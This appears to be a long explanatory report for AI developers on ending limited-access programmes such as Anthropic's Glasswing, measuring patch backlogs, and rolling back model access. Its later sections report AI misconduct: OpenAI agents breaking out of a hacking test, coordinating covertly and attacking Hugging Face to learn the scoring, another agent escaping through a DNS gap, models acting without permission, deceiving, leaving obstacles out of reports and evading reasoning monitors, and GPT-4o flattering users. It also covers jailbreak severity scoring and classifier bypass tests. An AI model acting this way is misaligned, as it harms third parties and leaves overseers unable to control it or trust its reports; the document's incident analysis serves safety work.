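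These figures came from 33 survey reports, and fewer than half of the organisations said how many flaws they had patched, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reported that over 9,300 patches had been released so far. That is about 7% of all the flaws, but the true share must be higher because many organisations counted their flaws but not their repairs.

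CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times greater. About 200 organisations had joined by June, so 33 reports would cover roughly a sixth of them. The estimate is therefore close to one that assumes the partners that did not respond found as much as those that did. They may well have found less, since organisations with impressive results have more reason to fill in a survey.

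Anthropic did not declare any goal met. In the October note on the project's page, Anthropic described the three new access tiers and said that existing members would move to Specialized Access. Its goal had also shifted along the way:

- In April, partners were to find and fix flaws in the software on which most other systems depend.
- In June, Anthropic wrote that it wanted the project to push institutions towards "operating norms" suited to cheap and powerful hacking tools. It planned to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and repairing them.
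- In August, Anthropic described the purpose as giving defenders "a window of time" before similar models reached everyone else.

Glasswing succeeded at finding flaws within weeks. It is much less clear whether it gave organisations enough time, because that depends on how many of those flaws they repaired before attackers caught up. Nobody can say whether it changed industry-wide norms without first defining what would count as a change.

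Glasswing also shows that several endings can overlap. In June, Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview and Fable 5 became available to the public. But Glasswing continued for almost four more months because the public version blocked much of the work Glasswing's members did. It ended as a separate project only with the move in October.

### From a project to a standing programme

Anthropic had better evidence for its safeguards than for its repairs. Better safeguards had been its condition for offering models like Mythos Preview widely. In October it published a test of the new tiers with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards:

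| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None, as for an ordinary customer | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The ordinary safeguards worked as Anthropic intended, though by the rule of three the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. The attempts also didn't come from people trying to trick the classifiers. With Red Team Access, the model succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 67.6% with no safeguards. On this kind of task, the blocks do nothing to stop someone with Red Team Access, so Anthropic relies on vetting and monitoring for protection.

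Anthropic moved Glasswing's members to an even less restricted tier, Specialized Access, without making them reapply for the models they already used. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids and explain what they can't do in the tier below. A company that joined Glasswing to scan its own software may not need a model that will help it attack a power grid.

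Keeping members' access was understandable because it avoided interrupting their repairs. Anthropic could also have avoided interrupting them by letting members keep their old terms for, say, 60 days while it checked which tier each one needed.

Anthropic also kept control of the programme and still writes its rules, although the US government helps review the top tier. In April, the company had suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be ideal for running such work in the medium term. After six months, it is probably too soon to say that Anthropic has abandoned that plan.

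Anthropic turned Glasswing into something permanent without completing it. This may have been better for defenders than shutting it down on schedule, because their work had barely begun to produce repairs. But Anthropic could easily have said so and published what remained undone.

### How the measure decides the answer

The figures for open-source software are more detailed than those for partners, because Anthropic publishes a dashboard that tracks flaws from first suspicion to repair. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the dashboard's figures for 22 May to an open-source security mailing list. He pointed out that Anthropic called a flaw "disclosed" once it had told the maintainers, even if the public still knew nothing about it. Anthropic (2026) published the latest figures on 2 November.

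| Measure | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Valid | 1,587 (91% of those assessed) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |

The May results included 23,019 suspected flaws and 97 patches, so people can cite them as evidence of either a triumph or a failure. The patches amounted to only 0.4% of the suspected flaws, but nobody had yet examined thousands of those. Among the roughly 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, maintainers had patched 75, or 14%.

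The 91% validity rate doesn't necessarily apply to 16,817 of the flaws, because the people checking them in May drew from the other 6,202, which Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that only 62% of the flaws they checked were high or critical. Software maintainers were stricter still. Garrity found in September that they gave one of the two top ratings to 51.3% of a set of flaws, while Claude had given one to 91.5% of the same set.

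Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate of valid findings includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate covers only findings that outside security firms reviewed. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without this review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. One project can't establish an overall rate, and curl has fewer real flaws left to find because people have examined its code unusually closely for years. Still, its maintainer had to review and reject 19 reports,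 and that work would not add to Anthropic's count of repairs.

A developer could also measure what happens outside its own programme. Notable organisations published about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview's release, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). The increase is consistent with Glasswing working as intended, but many defenders were also using other models, and it doesn't show how many systems people have updated.

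Attacks are closer to what defenders care about, but they are harder to interpret. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. VulnCheck linked only one confirmed attack to Glasswing's findings. This could mean that most of the flaws were never worth exploiting, or that defenders repaired the dangerous ones in time. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without the programme.

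### What outsiders can check

In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. He had a good point about the lack of detail. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but gave no evidence for this in the post.

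Anthropic can't publish everything, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Its partial solution is a ledger of cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different code. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding first and the details after the repair. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not altered the finding since publishing the hash.

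This makes it hard to invent findings after the fact, but it doesn't show that a finding was correct or that the ledger is complete. In early November, the ledger had 7,349 entries for 37,966 suspected flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates among those entries, 419 that had been withdrawn, and only 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed.

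On its dashboard, Anthropic reported 629 patched flaws, almost three times as many as in the ledger. The waiting period before Anthropic reveals details in the ledger may explain some of the gap. But Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, when the figures were 421 and 202. Until Anthropic reconciles the two counts, outsiders can trace only about a third of the repairs it reports.

### Clearing time

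A percentage of repaired flaws doesn't say when the work will be finished. For that, a developer can estimate the clearing time, which is how long it will take to work through the backlog at the current pace:

clearing time = backlog / (fix rate − arrival rate)

The backlog is the number of reported flaws that still need a patch. The fix rate is the number patched per day, and the arrival rate is the number of new reports per day. Suppose a hospital software company has 120 unpatched flaws, patches six a day and receives two new reports a day. Its backlog shrinks by four a day and will be cleared in 30 days. If the company patched two a day and received six, the formula would give a negative number, meaning the backlog is growing and the company will never clear it at that pace.

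On 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported, which left 1,499. If they made those repairs in the 45 days since Glasswing's launch, they fixed about 2.16 a day. With no new reports at all, the calculation is:

1,499 / 2.16 ≈ 695 days

At that pace, maintainers would have finished in April 2028. This estimate depends on several assumptions, and changing them can make the date much earlier or later.

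The estimate assumes that all the repairs happened after the launch. Anthropic had been scanning open-source projects for "the last few months", so maintainers may have made some of them earlier. If the 97 repairs took 90 days, the clearing time would be about 1,390 days. But Anthropic said it was probably missing some repairs, because maintainers don't always announce them. A higher count would shorten the estimate.

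The calculation also assumes that every report describes something a maintainer will eventually fix. As of May, Anthropic had forwarded 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without checking them first. Any that turned out to be false alarms should be subtracted from the backlog.

Maintainers would need the 695 days even on the most generous assumption, that Anthropic stopped reporting flaws. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by then, or about 35 a day if it sent them all after the launch. Maintainers were fixing about two a day, so the backlog was growing quickly.

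Anthropic had answered this kind of criticism in advance. In May it wrote that there were few patches partly because it was still early in the 90 days that researchers conventionally give maintainers before publishing a flaw, and that it expected many more soon. This was reasonable, since a repair that takes two months can't appear in a count taken after six weeks. Anthropic also acknowledged that the low number reflected a real problem and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

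It reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average probably covers only finished repairs. If so, it understates how long repairs take, because early in any such programme the slow ones aren't finished yet.

### The calculation in November

By 2 November, 164 days later, the 90-day window had closed for every flaw in the May figures. Maintainers had patched 532 more flaws, or about 3.2 a day, 50% faster than before. But Anthropic had added 3,491 reports, or about 21 a day, so the backlog had tripled to 4,458 and was growing by 18 a day.

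At those rates maintainers will never clear it. They would have to work more than six times faster just to keep it from growing. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws altogether, they would still need:

4,458 / 3.24 ≈ 1,375 days, or almost four years

Unvetted reports make this estimate too pessimistic, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. If half of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly were false alarms, the backlog would be about 2,850, and maintainers would need roughly 880 days to clear it.

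More patches had come by November, as Anthropic's reply said they would, but the 90-day window explained only a small part of the delay. Even if all 629 recorded repairs were of flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of the 1,596 reports made by that date. More than 60% would have had no recorded patch after at least 164 days. The share repaired could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals, and maintainers may have made repairs it doesn't know about.

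Garrity counted only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November. At that rate, about one every four days, fixing the remaining 4,866 flaws would take more than 50 years. The low count almost certainly reflects how Anthropic updates the ledger more than how maintainers work. A developer should check for delays in updating records before it bases any decision on how long a backlog will take to clear.

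Suspected flaws also queue at Anthropic before they reach maintainers. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send maintainers all 23,019 suspected flaws at its pace until then. Anthropic has since added about 91 suspected flaws a day, more than four times the rate at which it has added reports. In October it said that its capacity to check findings was still the bottleneck, and it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This will shorten Anthropic's queue but lengthen the maintainers' queue unless they also get more help.

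Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, the scanning product, companies used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed much of the difference in speed from open-source projects to companies fixing their own code, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A developer could therefore declare a limited phase complete for companies that repair their own software while continuing it for open-source projects.

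### Limits set by law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two rules about how a limited phase should end. Neither clearly covers a programme like Glasswing, because a tool for finding flaws in one's own code isn't in itself on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but both address problems that Glasswing left open.

Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a public authority's supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The company and the authority agree on a plan beforehand. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what the participants learned. The company can use this report as evidence that it complies with the Act, and other regulators must take it positively into account.

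An exit report is harder to game than a developer's own announcement, because someone else writes it and can compare the results with the original plan. But it doesn't certify that the system is safe, and a developer that proposes an easy plan may get a flattering report. The public will see the report only if the developer and the authority both agree to publish it.

Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, such as a trial on real applicants of a tool that sorts job applications. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it once, by up to six more months, if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why it needs the time. It must also notify the authority when the test ends and report the final outcomes.

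A test must end within a year of starting, including any extension beyond the first six months. To get the extension, the company only has to notify the authority and explain why it needs more time. The article doesn't require a separate approval. A stricter rule would require the company to show what it had achieved in the first six months.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a developer should confirm both articles in the current consolidated text before relying on these terms.

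Glasswing lasted 182 days, so it would have met the six-month limit by one day. A rule like Article 60 would also have required Anthropic to report the final outcomes to an authority. That duty would have been more useful than the time limit, because it applies even when a developer ends one programme by starting another.

### Northmoor's completion statement

Northmoor's scope statement for Tern 4 has an end date, 30 July 2027, but not a goal. Northmoor could attach the following statement before the first organisation starts work, again with placeholder numbers:

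1. **Goal.** By 16 July, users have released patches for at least 90% of the serious flaws that they confirmed by 16 April. At June's rates, they would clear the remaining backlog within 60 days.
2. **Evidence.** Each organisation reports its confirmed flaws, patches and new reports every month. Helen Osei picks 50 patches at random and checks that each one works and that customers can install it.
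3. **Changes to the goal.** Northmoor may change the goal only before 16 April. It publishes the old wording beside the new one.
4. **Missed goal.** If users miss the goal, Northmoor says so. Priya Raman may still use the one extension that the scope statement allows.
5. **Replacement.** If Tern 5 replaces Tern 4, Northmoor writes a new scope statement for it. Users get notice before Tern 4 retires, and the final report on Tern 4 is still due.
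6. **Standing programme.** If Northmoor makes the programme permanent, each organisation applies for the access it needs now. Its old access continues for up to 60 days while Northmoor decides.
7. **Final report.** Within 30 days of the end, Northmoor publishes the numbers of suspected, confirmed, reported and patched flaws, with the definition of each. It also lists any incidents and names the person responsible for following up the flaws that remain.

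## Rolling back access by the developer's own decision

In its completion statement, Northmoor assumes that Tern 4 will run until July without serious trouble. If serious trouble comes before then, the company may have to cut access at night, before anyone understands the cause. It will handle this much better if someone has already written down the options.

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a scheme for developers to decide on rolling back access. They based it on US government guidance on computer security incidents. They argued that tests before release will miss some dangers, and that users keep finding ways to make a deployed model more capable, for example by connecting it to other software. Developers therefore need to be able to restrict some users or uses quickly.

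### From the first alarm to restored access

The scheme has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. After the preparation, a developer has eight things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Detect the problem. Warnings can come from automated monitors, repeated tests of the deployed model, customers, journalists or outside researchers. In June Anthropic announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.
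2. Grade its severity. A reviewer first rules out false alarms and approved activity that resembles an attack, such as a penetration test, and then estimates how much harm could follow and how soon.
3. Choose the smallest sufficient measure. It has to stop the harm from people the developer hasn't noticed yet, as well as from the user who set off the alarm.
4. Carry it out on every platform. The same model can have different names in different places. On Amazon's cloud, for example, OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol to Daybreak Blue customers under a special identifier, which an engineer who blocks only the usual name could miss.
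5. Notify the people affected, beginning with customers whose work protects lives. Government agencies may need to know too, as may other developers whose models could have the same fault.
6. Repair the cause. Banning a user contains an incident, but the next user can repeat it until the developer changes the model or its safeguards.
7. Test the repair, preferably with outsiders, and look for new faults. Anthropic's repaired classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique that had alarmed the US government in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.
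8. Restore access, and find out why earlier checks missed the problem. Anthropic brought Fable back on its own platforms first and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds afterwards.

The order is only rough because a developer often has to contain a problem before grading its severity. If an agent is attacking a stranger's server, for example, someone should stop the agent before discussing how severe the incident is.

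### The ladder of measures

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the possible measures into restrictions on users, on the frequency of use, on capabilities and on use cases, with shutdown as the last resort. They also wanted developers to have fallbacks ready, such as an older model. The measures form a ladder, from the narrowest to the widest:

| Measure | When it may be enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
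| Block a task | The harmful requests or answers have something recognisable in common | Harmless requests that look similar fail too |
| Lower the limits on prompts, users or applications | The harm depends on volume, as with mass disinformation | One request can still do damage |
| Remove a tool, such as web browsing | The model can do harm only by acting on other systems | Agents that depend on the tool stop working |
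| Cut off users, or keep only an approved list | The developer knows who is responsible, or trusts only a few customers | Attackers may take over an approved account |
| Substitute an older model | The fault appeared with the new model | The older model may have the same fault |
| Shut the model down | Nobody knows the cause, or no smaller measure works | Every user loses the model, including defenders |

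A developer doesn't need to work through these measures in order, and it can combine them. O'Brien and colleagues explain the scheme with invented incidents. In one, a company finds that people are using its model to run a political destabilisation campaign. It lowers the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except approved customers in areas such as energy and emergency services, and keeps this limit for several months while it tracks down the attackers.

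In another of their incidents, attackers use a rival's leaked model to write prompts that get past a company's filters. The company considers the smaller measure of limiting access to approved customers, but decides it would fail because the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts. It therefore shuts its own model down completely.

An older model can also be a poor substitute. In a third incident, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. The company shuts it down and keeps the earlier versions off until it has checked whether they would do the same.

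*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restated the scheme and stressed that a developer also needs fixed thresholds and continuous logging. These matter most for narrow measures, such as removing a single tool, because the developer needs records showing that the tool was the problem, which it would not need to switch off the whole model.

OpenAI has automated the narrowest measures for Astra. If the monitor detects a possibly unauthorised action, it can pause that one task. A ChatGPT or Codex user may then be able to review the action and continue, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts it considers risky. Both measures leave the rest of the service running, so OpenAI can use them on fairly weak evidence.

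The decision to shut down a model becomes harder as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few customers could have built anything on either in that time. A company that shuts down a model inside hospital software a year after launch could cause deaths, so developers have good reason to prepare measures short of shutdown well.

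### Grading a safeguard bypass

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide whether to respond that night or in the next routine update. Developers had no shared way to make this judgement, and neither did governments. After the government's order in June led to the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic proposed that the industry score each bypass on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
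- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little human effort an attacker needs to turn the bypass into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the bypass could cause real harm. For the most severe cases, such as a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

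Two invented bypasses of Tern 4 show how the scores work. In the first, a prompt on a public forum gets the model to list known flaws in two old hospital scheduling programs. In the second, a researcher spends three days developing a method that makes Tern 4 write self-spreading malware and design phishing campaigns, and reports it privately to Northmoor. With each criterion scored from 0 to 3, reasonable scores would be:

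| Criterion | Forum prompt | Researcher's method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: free scanners find the same flaws | 3: Tern 4 performs as if it had no safeguards |
| Breadth | 1: two similar programs | 3: two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3: works at the first attempt | 1: takes an expert and many retries |
| Discoverability | 3: anyone can read it | 0: one person knows it |
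| Sum | 7 | 7 |

The sums are equal, but the cases need different responses. Northmoor can fix the first in its next update, because attackers gain nothing from it. It should block the tasks in the second immediately and search its 30 days of records for anyone else who has used the method. If the researcher's method then leaks, its discoverability rises to 3 and others can copy it with much less effort, so Northmoor has to score it again.

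Anthropic published an early draft of the full Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, IT Brief New Zealand reported. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a later version in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum scores four similar criteria from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest, which prevents the two Tern 4 cases from being wrongly treated alike.

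The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. It warns that a bypass with a score of zero may still do harm, and says developers should handle such a bypass under their ordinary policies. The scale's baseline moves as public tools improve, so the same bypass could score 2 this year and 0 in 2028. A developer should therefore record, with each score, the date and the tools used for comparison.

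Letting developers write the scale creates an obvious conflict of interest. The June bypass would have scored very low on capability gain, because much weaker models could reproduce what Fable had done. Anthropic's proposal therefore supported its own view that the government had overreacted. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* pointed to the company's ambition to set rules for everyone but agreed that the bypass was "minor" at most, though it acknowledged knowing little about the specifics. The criteria seem sensible. The greater risk is that a developer will rate its own bypasses as less serious than they are, which an outside scorer could prevent.

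The scale also covers only cases where people defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone tricking them into it, so there was no bypass to score. For incidents like this, a developer needs to grade what the agent did, whether it could have done worse, and whether it stopped when told to.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known reversal came a year before Project Glasswing and concerned how a model treated users, not hacking. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash.

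OpenAI explained the mistake publicly on 2 May. Its automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched. Its launch checks included no specific test for flattery.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, two days after the rollout. This took effect quickly but dealt with only part of the problem. On 28 April OpenAI began to replace the update with the previous version. The replacement took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI withdrew the update permanently but kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until much later. It said that in future it would block a launch over behaviour like this even if the measurements looked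 good.

A developer can limit the damage as OpenAI did, by keeping the previous version ready to run and using a quick partial measure while it prepares the full one. But an alarm based on user satisfaction would not have gone off, because the users in the trial were satisfied.

### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

A developer may also have to stop using a model inside its own company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internal model built for long-running tasks. A much more serious failure of control happened the same month.

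From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR later counted about 1,200 agents that had set up a shared message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

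By then it was too late to contain the attack, so OpenAI took measures to prevent another one. It paused certain frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. Meanwhile it improved the isolation of its training systems, tightened network controls, expanded monitoring and raised its alignment requirements. It then resumed smaller work under stricter rules but did not yet resume larger runs for future versions of Astra. On 28 August, 39 days after OpenAI identified its agents, it restarted the large run because the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

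Restoring access in this order was sensible because OpenAI could check whether the new controls worked on small runs before relying on them for a large one. OpenAI's account listed the kinds of control it had added, but not a standard they had to meet that outsiders could have used to predict or challenge the restart.

OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that its customer safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the agents were more dangerous in the company's own tests than in its products. A rollback plan that covers only customers would not have applied to this incident.

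The incident also affected users, because OpenAI delayed Astra's release in August. Axios reported that OpenAI announced the delay only days before it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber. That model had reached only the High level in cybersecurity, so defenders got a specialised tool during the delay without getting the model that worried OpenAI most. Astra seemed better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour with Astra as with Sol.

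The controls OpenAI had added since July did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in the company's handling of DNS (the system that translates website names into network addresses) and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

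OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September. It then halted training, evaluation and all tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. This second pause covered more kinds of work than the August one, although the agent had done much less harm this time. OpenAI had reason to be stricter because the escape showed that its repairs after July had left at least one way out.

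The time to detection had fallen from about a week to 15 minutes, and most of the remaining delay came after the alert. An agent that makes one attempt a minute could make about 150 attempts in two and a half hours, so a monitor that can stop a run by itself is far more valuable than one that only alerts people.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. This was a cancelled launch rather than a rollback, since customers never had the model. But the decision was similar because OpenAI had found a fault and had to say what would be good enough.

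GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at pushing through difficult tasks but worse at respecting limits. It sometimes continued without asking for permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also behaved more deceptively and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and communicating with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

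These faults partly come from the same trait. A developer that trains a model to give up less easily may also teach it to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI announced no return date and released the next version instead.

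GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November, 50 days later, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The best public evidence of what had changed is in the new model's system card, which thezvi quoted at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agentic work, apparently reversing the decline seen in GPT-6.1. It was also more capable, scoring 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

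OpenAI also narrowed the terms so that only customers approved for Daybreak Red would get fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests. It expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of its internal training and tests. After finding that the new model was easier to jailbreak, it adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse.

The model's behavior also changed. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reported that the model may now propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. Customers can make it more persistent by using OpenAI's suggested instructions, which tell it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and check before doing anything destructive. This leaves part of the trade-off between persistence and caution to the customer, who knows how much harm a mistake could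 do.

Poor communication, one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, remains in some form in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 Astra may still report much more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, or OpenAI may have decided that omissions matter less if the model stays within its limits. Outsiders would need scores for all three models on the same test to tell which explanation is right.

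thezvi objected that similar scores are a worse result than they appear, because a newer model is more likely to recognise a test and behave well for it. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it would apply to almost any successor. It supports OpenAI's decision to add monitoring and restrict access instead of relying on the test scores alone.

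### What no rollback recovers

A developer can stop a model from answering new requests, but no rollback measure can undo the answers it has already given. If a user has circulated a model's design for a dangerous pathogen, banning that user doesn't remove the copies. It's still worth fixing the fault that let the model produce the design, so that nobody obtains another.

A developer cannot recall model weights once others have copies, whether it published them or a thief took them. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing the full model's weights in November 2019. Cloud companies offer a partial remedy, because large deployments usually run on their machines. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that these companies check who rents large amounts of computing power, trace harmful deployments and shut them down. These measures would not reach a small deployment on someone's own hardware.

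Some of a model's abilities can also pass to other models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If a rival has already collected enough answers, suspending the original model does not affect the copy's abilities. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra, but such protections help only before the answers are copied.

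Taking a model offline does not fix the flaws it has found in other people's software. Attackers who know about a flaw can keep exploiting it until the software's maintainers release a patch and users install it. Shutting down access for everyone may even slow the repair, because defenders lose the tool they were using to write patches. The developer should therefore keep a record of the flaws its model has found and, where it can do so safely, leave defenders with a fallback model.

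A developer should be readier to withdraw access early when waiting could lead to a permanent loss. It can't retrieve leaked model weights, but if it cuts off a customer by mistake, it can restore access, apologise and offer a refund.

### Fixed triggers or judgement

A fixed trigger commits a developer in advance to taking a specific measure if a monitor records a specific event. The main argument for such triggers is speed. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, less time than OpenAI needed in September to stop a run after the alert. Stock exchanges and nuclear power plants use automatic shutdowns for this reason.

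A trigger also limits commercial pressure. Whoever decides on a shutdown will have customers calling and competitors ready to take their business, and may have signed contracts that guarantee minimum uptime. A strict rule is easier to agree on before launch, when nobody knows whose revenue it will reduce.

But a trigger responds only to what someone thought of measuring. The numbers for the GPT-4o update looked good, and it took human unease to notice what was wrong. A trigger may also respond much later than its number suggests. In the incident with the stolen computing power, O'Brien and colleagues imagined an automatic limit that trips when users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. People see only about one in ten of the faulty responses, because software handles the rest. If the percentage refers to all responses, the limit trips when:

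faulty share × 0.1 = 0.03

The faulty share is then 30%, ten times the number in the rule.

Triggers can be too sensitive as well. Staff who get hundreds of false alarms begin to ignore them, and an attacker who learns the rule might trip it deliberately to cut off defenders' access to the model. Security teams also sometimes want to watch an intruder long enough to identify them, and an automatic ban would warn the intruder.

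The choice depends a lot on the cost of a mistake. Suppose, in invented units, that pausing one account costs 1, shutting the model down costs 1,000, and the feared attack would cost 10,000. Pausing the account would prevent half of the expected damage and a shutdown all of it. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, a pause is worthwhile when:

*p* × 5,000 > 1, so *p* > 0.02%

Going on to a full shutdown prevents another 5,000 in damage for an extra cost of 999, so it is worthwhile when:

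*p* × 5,000 > 999, so *p* > 20%

Software can pause an account on a faint suspicion, but a person should usually look at the evidence before shutting down the whole service. If the attack would cost 10 million, however, even a 0.02% chance of it is enough to justify a full shutdown. When a catastrophe is possible, the model should be switched off before people investigate.

A trigger is better for the first, narrow, reversible measure, while judgement is better for deciding whether to restore access, when there is time to gather evidence. Between these two steps, a developer can set a deadline of, say, 30 minutes, after which the stronger measure takes effect if nobody has decided. In September, such a rule would have stopped OpenAI's training run long before two and a half hours had passed.

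It also helps to let many people stop a model but very few restart it. Toyota let any worker on its production line stop the line by pulling a cord. In the stolen-computing example, the head of the security team shuts the model down at about five in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep, because the written plan allows it.

### Northmoor's rollback plan

Northmoor can calibrate its triggers using the violation rate it already expects, which is about two a day at full use, or 0.14 for each of its 15 organisations. If violations are independent, at least one organisation will have two or more in a day about once a week, and three or more about once every five months. One violation in a day is therefore routine, but three from the same organisation are a good indication that something has changed.

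The other numbers in the plan are placeholders, as before.

| Trigger | First measure | Who decides what follows | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall blocks an agent's connection to an unregistered machine | Software stops the run. | The duty officer, within an hour | The officer has examined the run and found the cause. |
| Three such blocks at one organisation in a day | Software removes Tern 4's network tools there. | The duty officer, within two hours | The same tasks run 100 times on a test network without a violation. |
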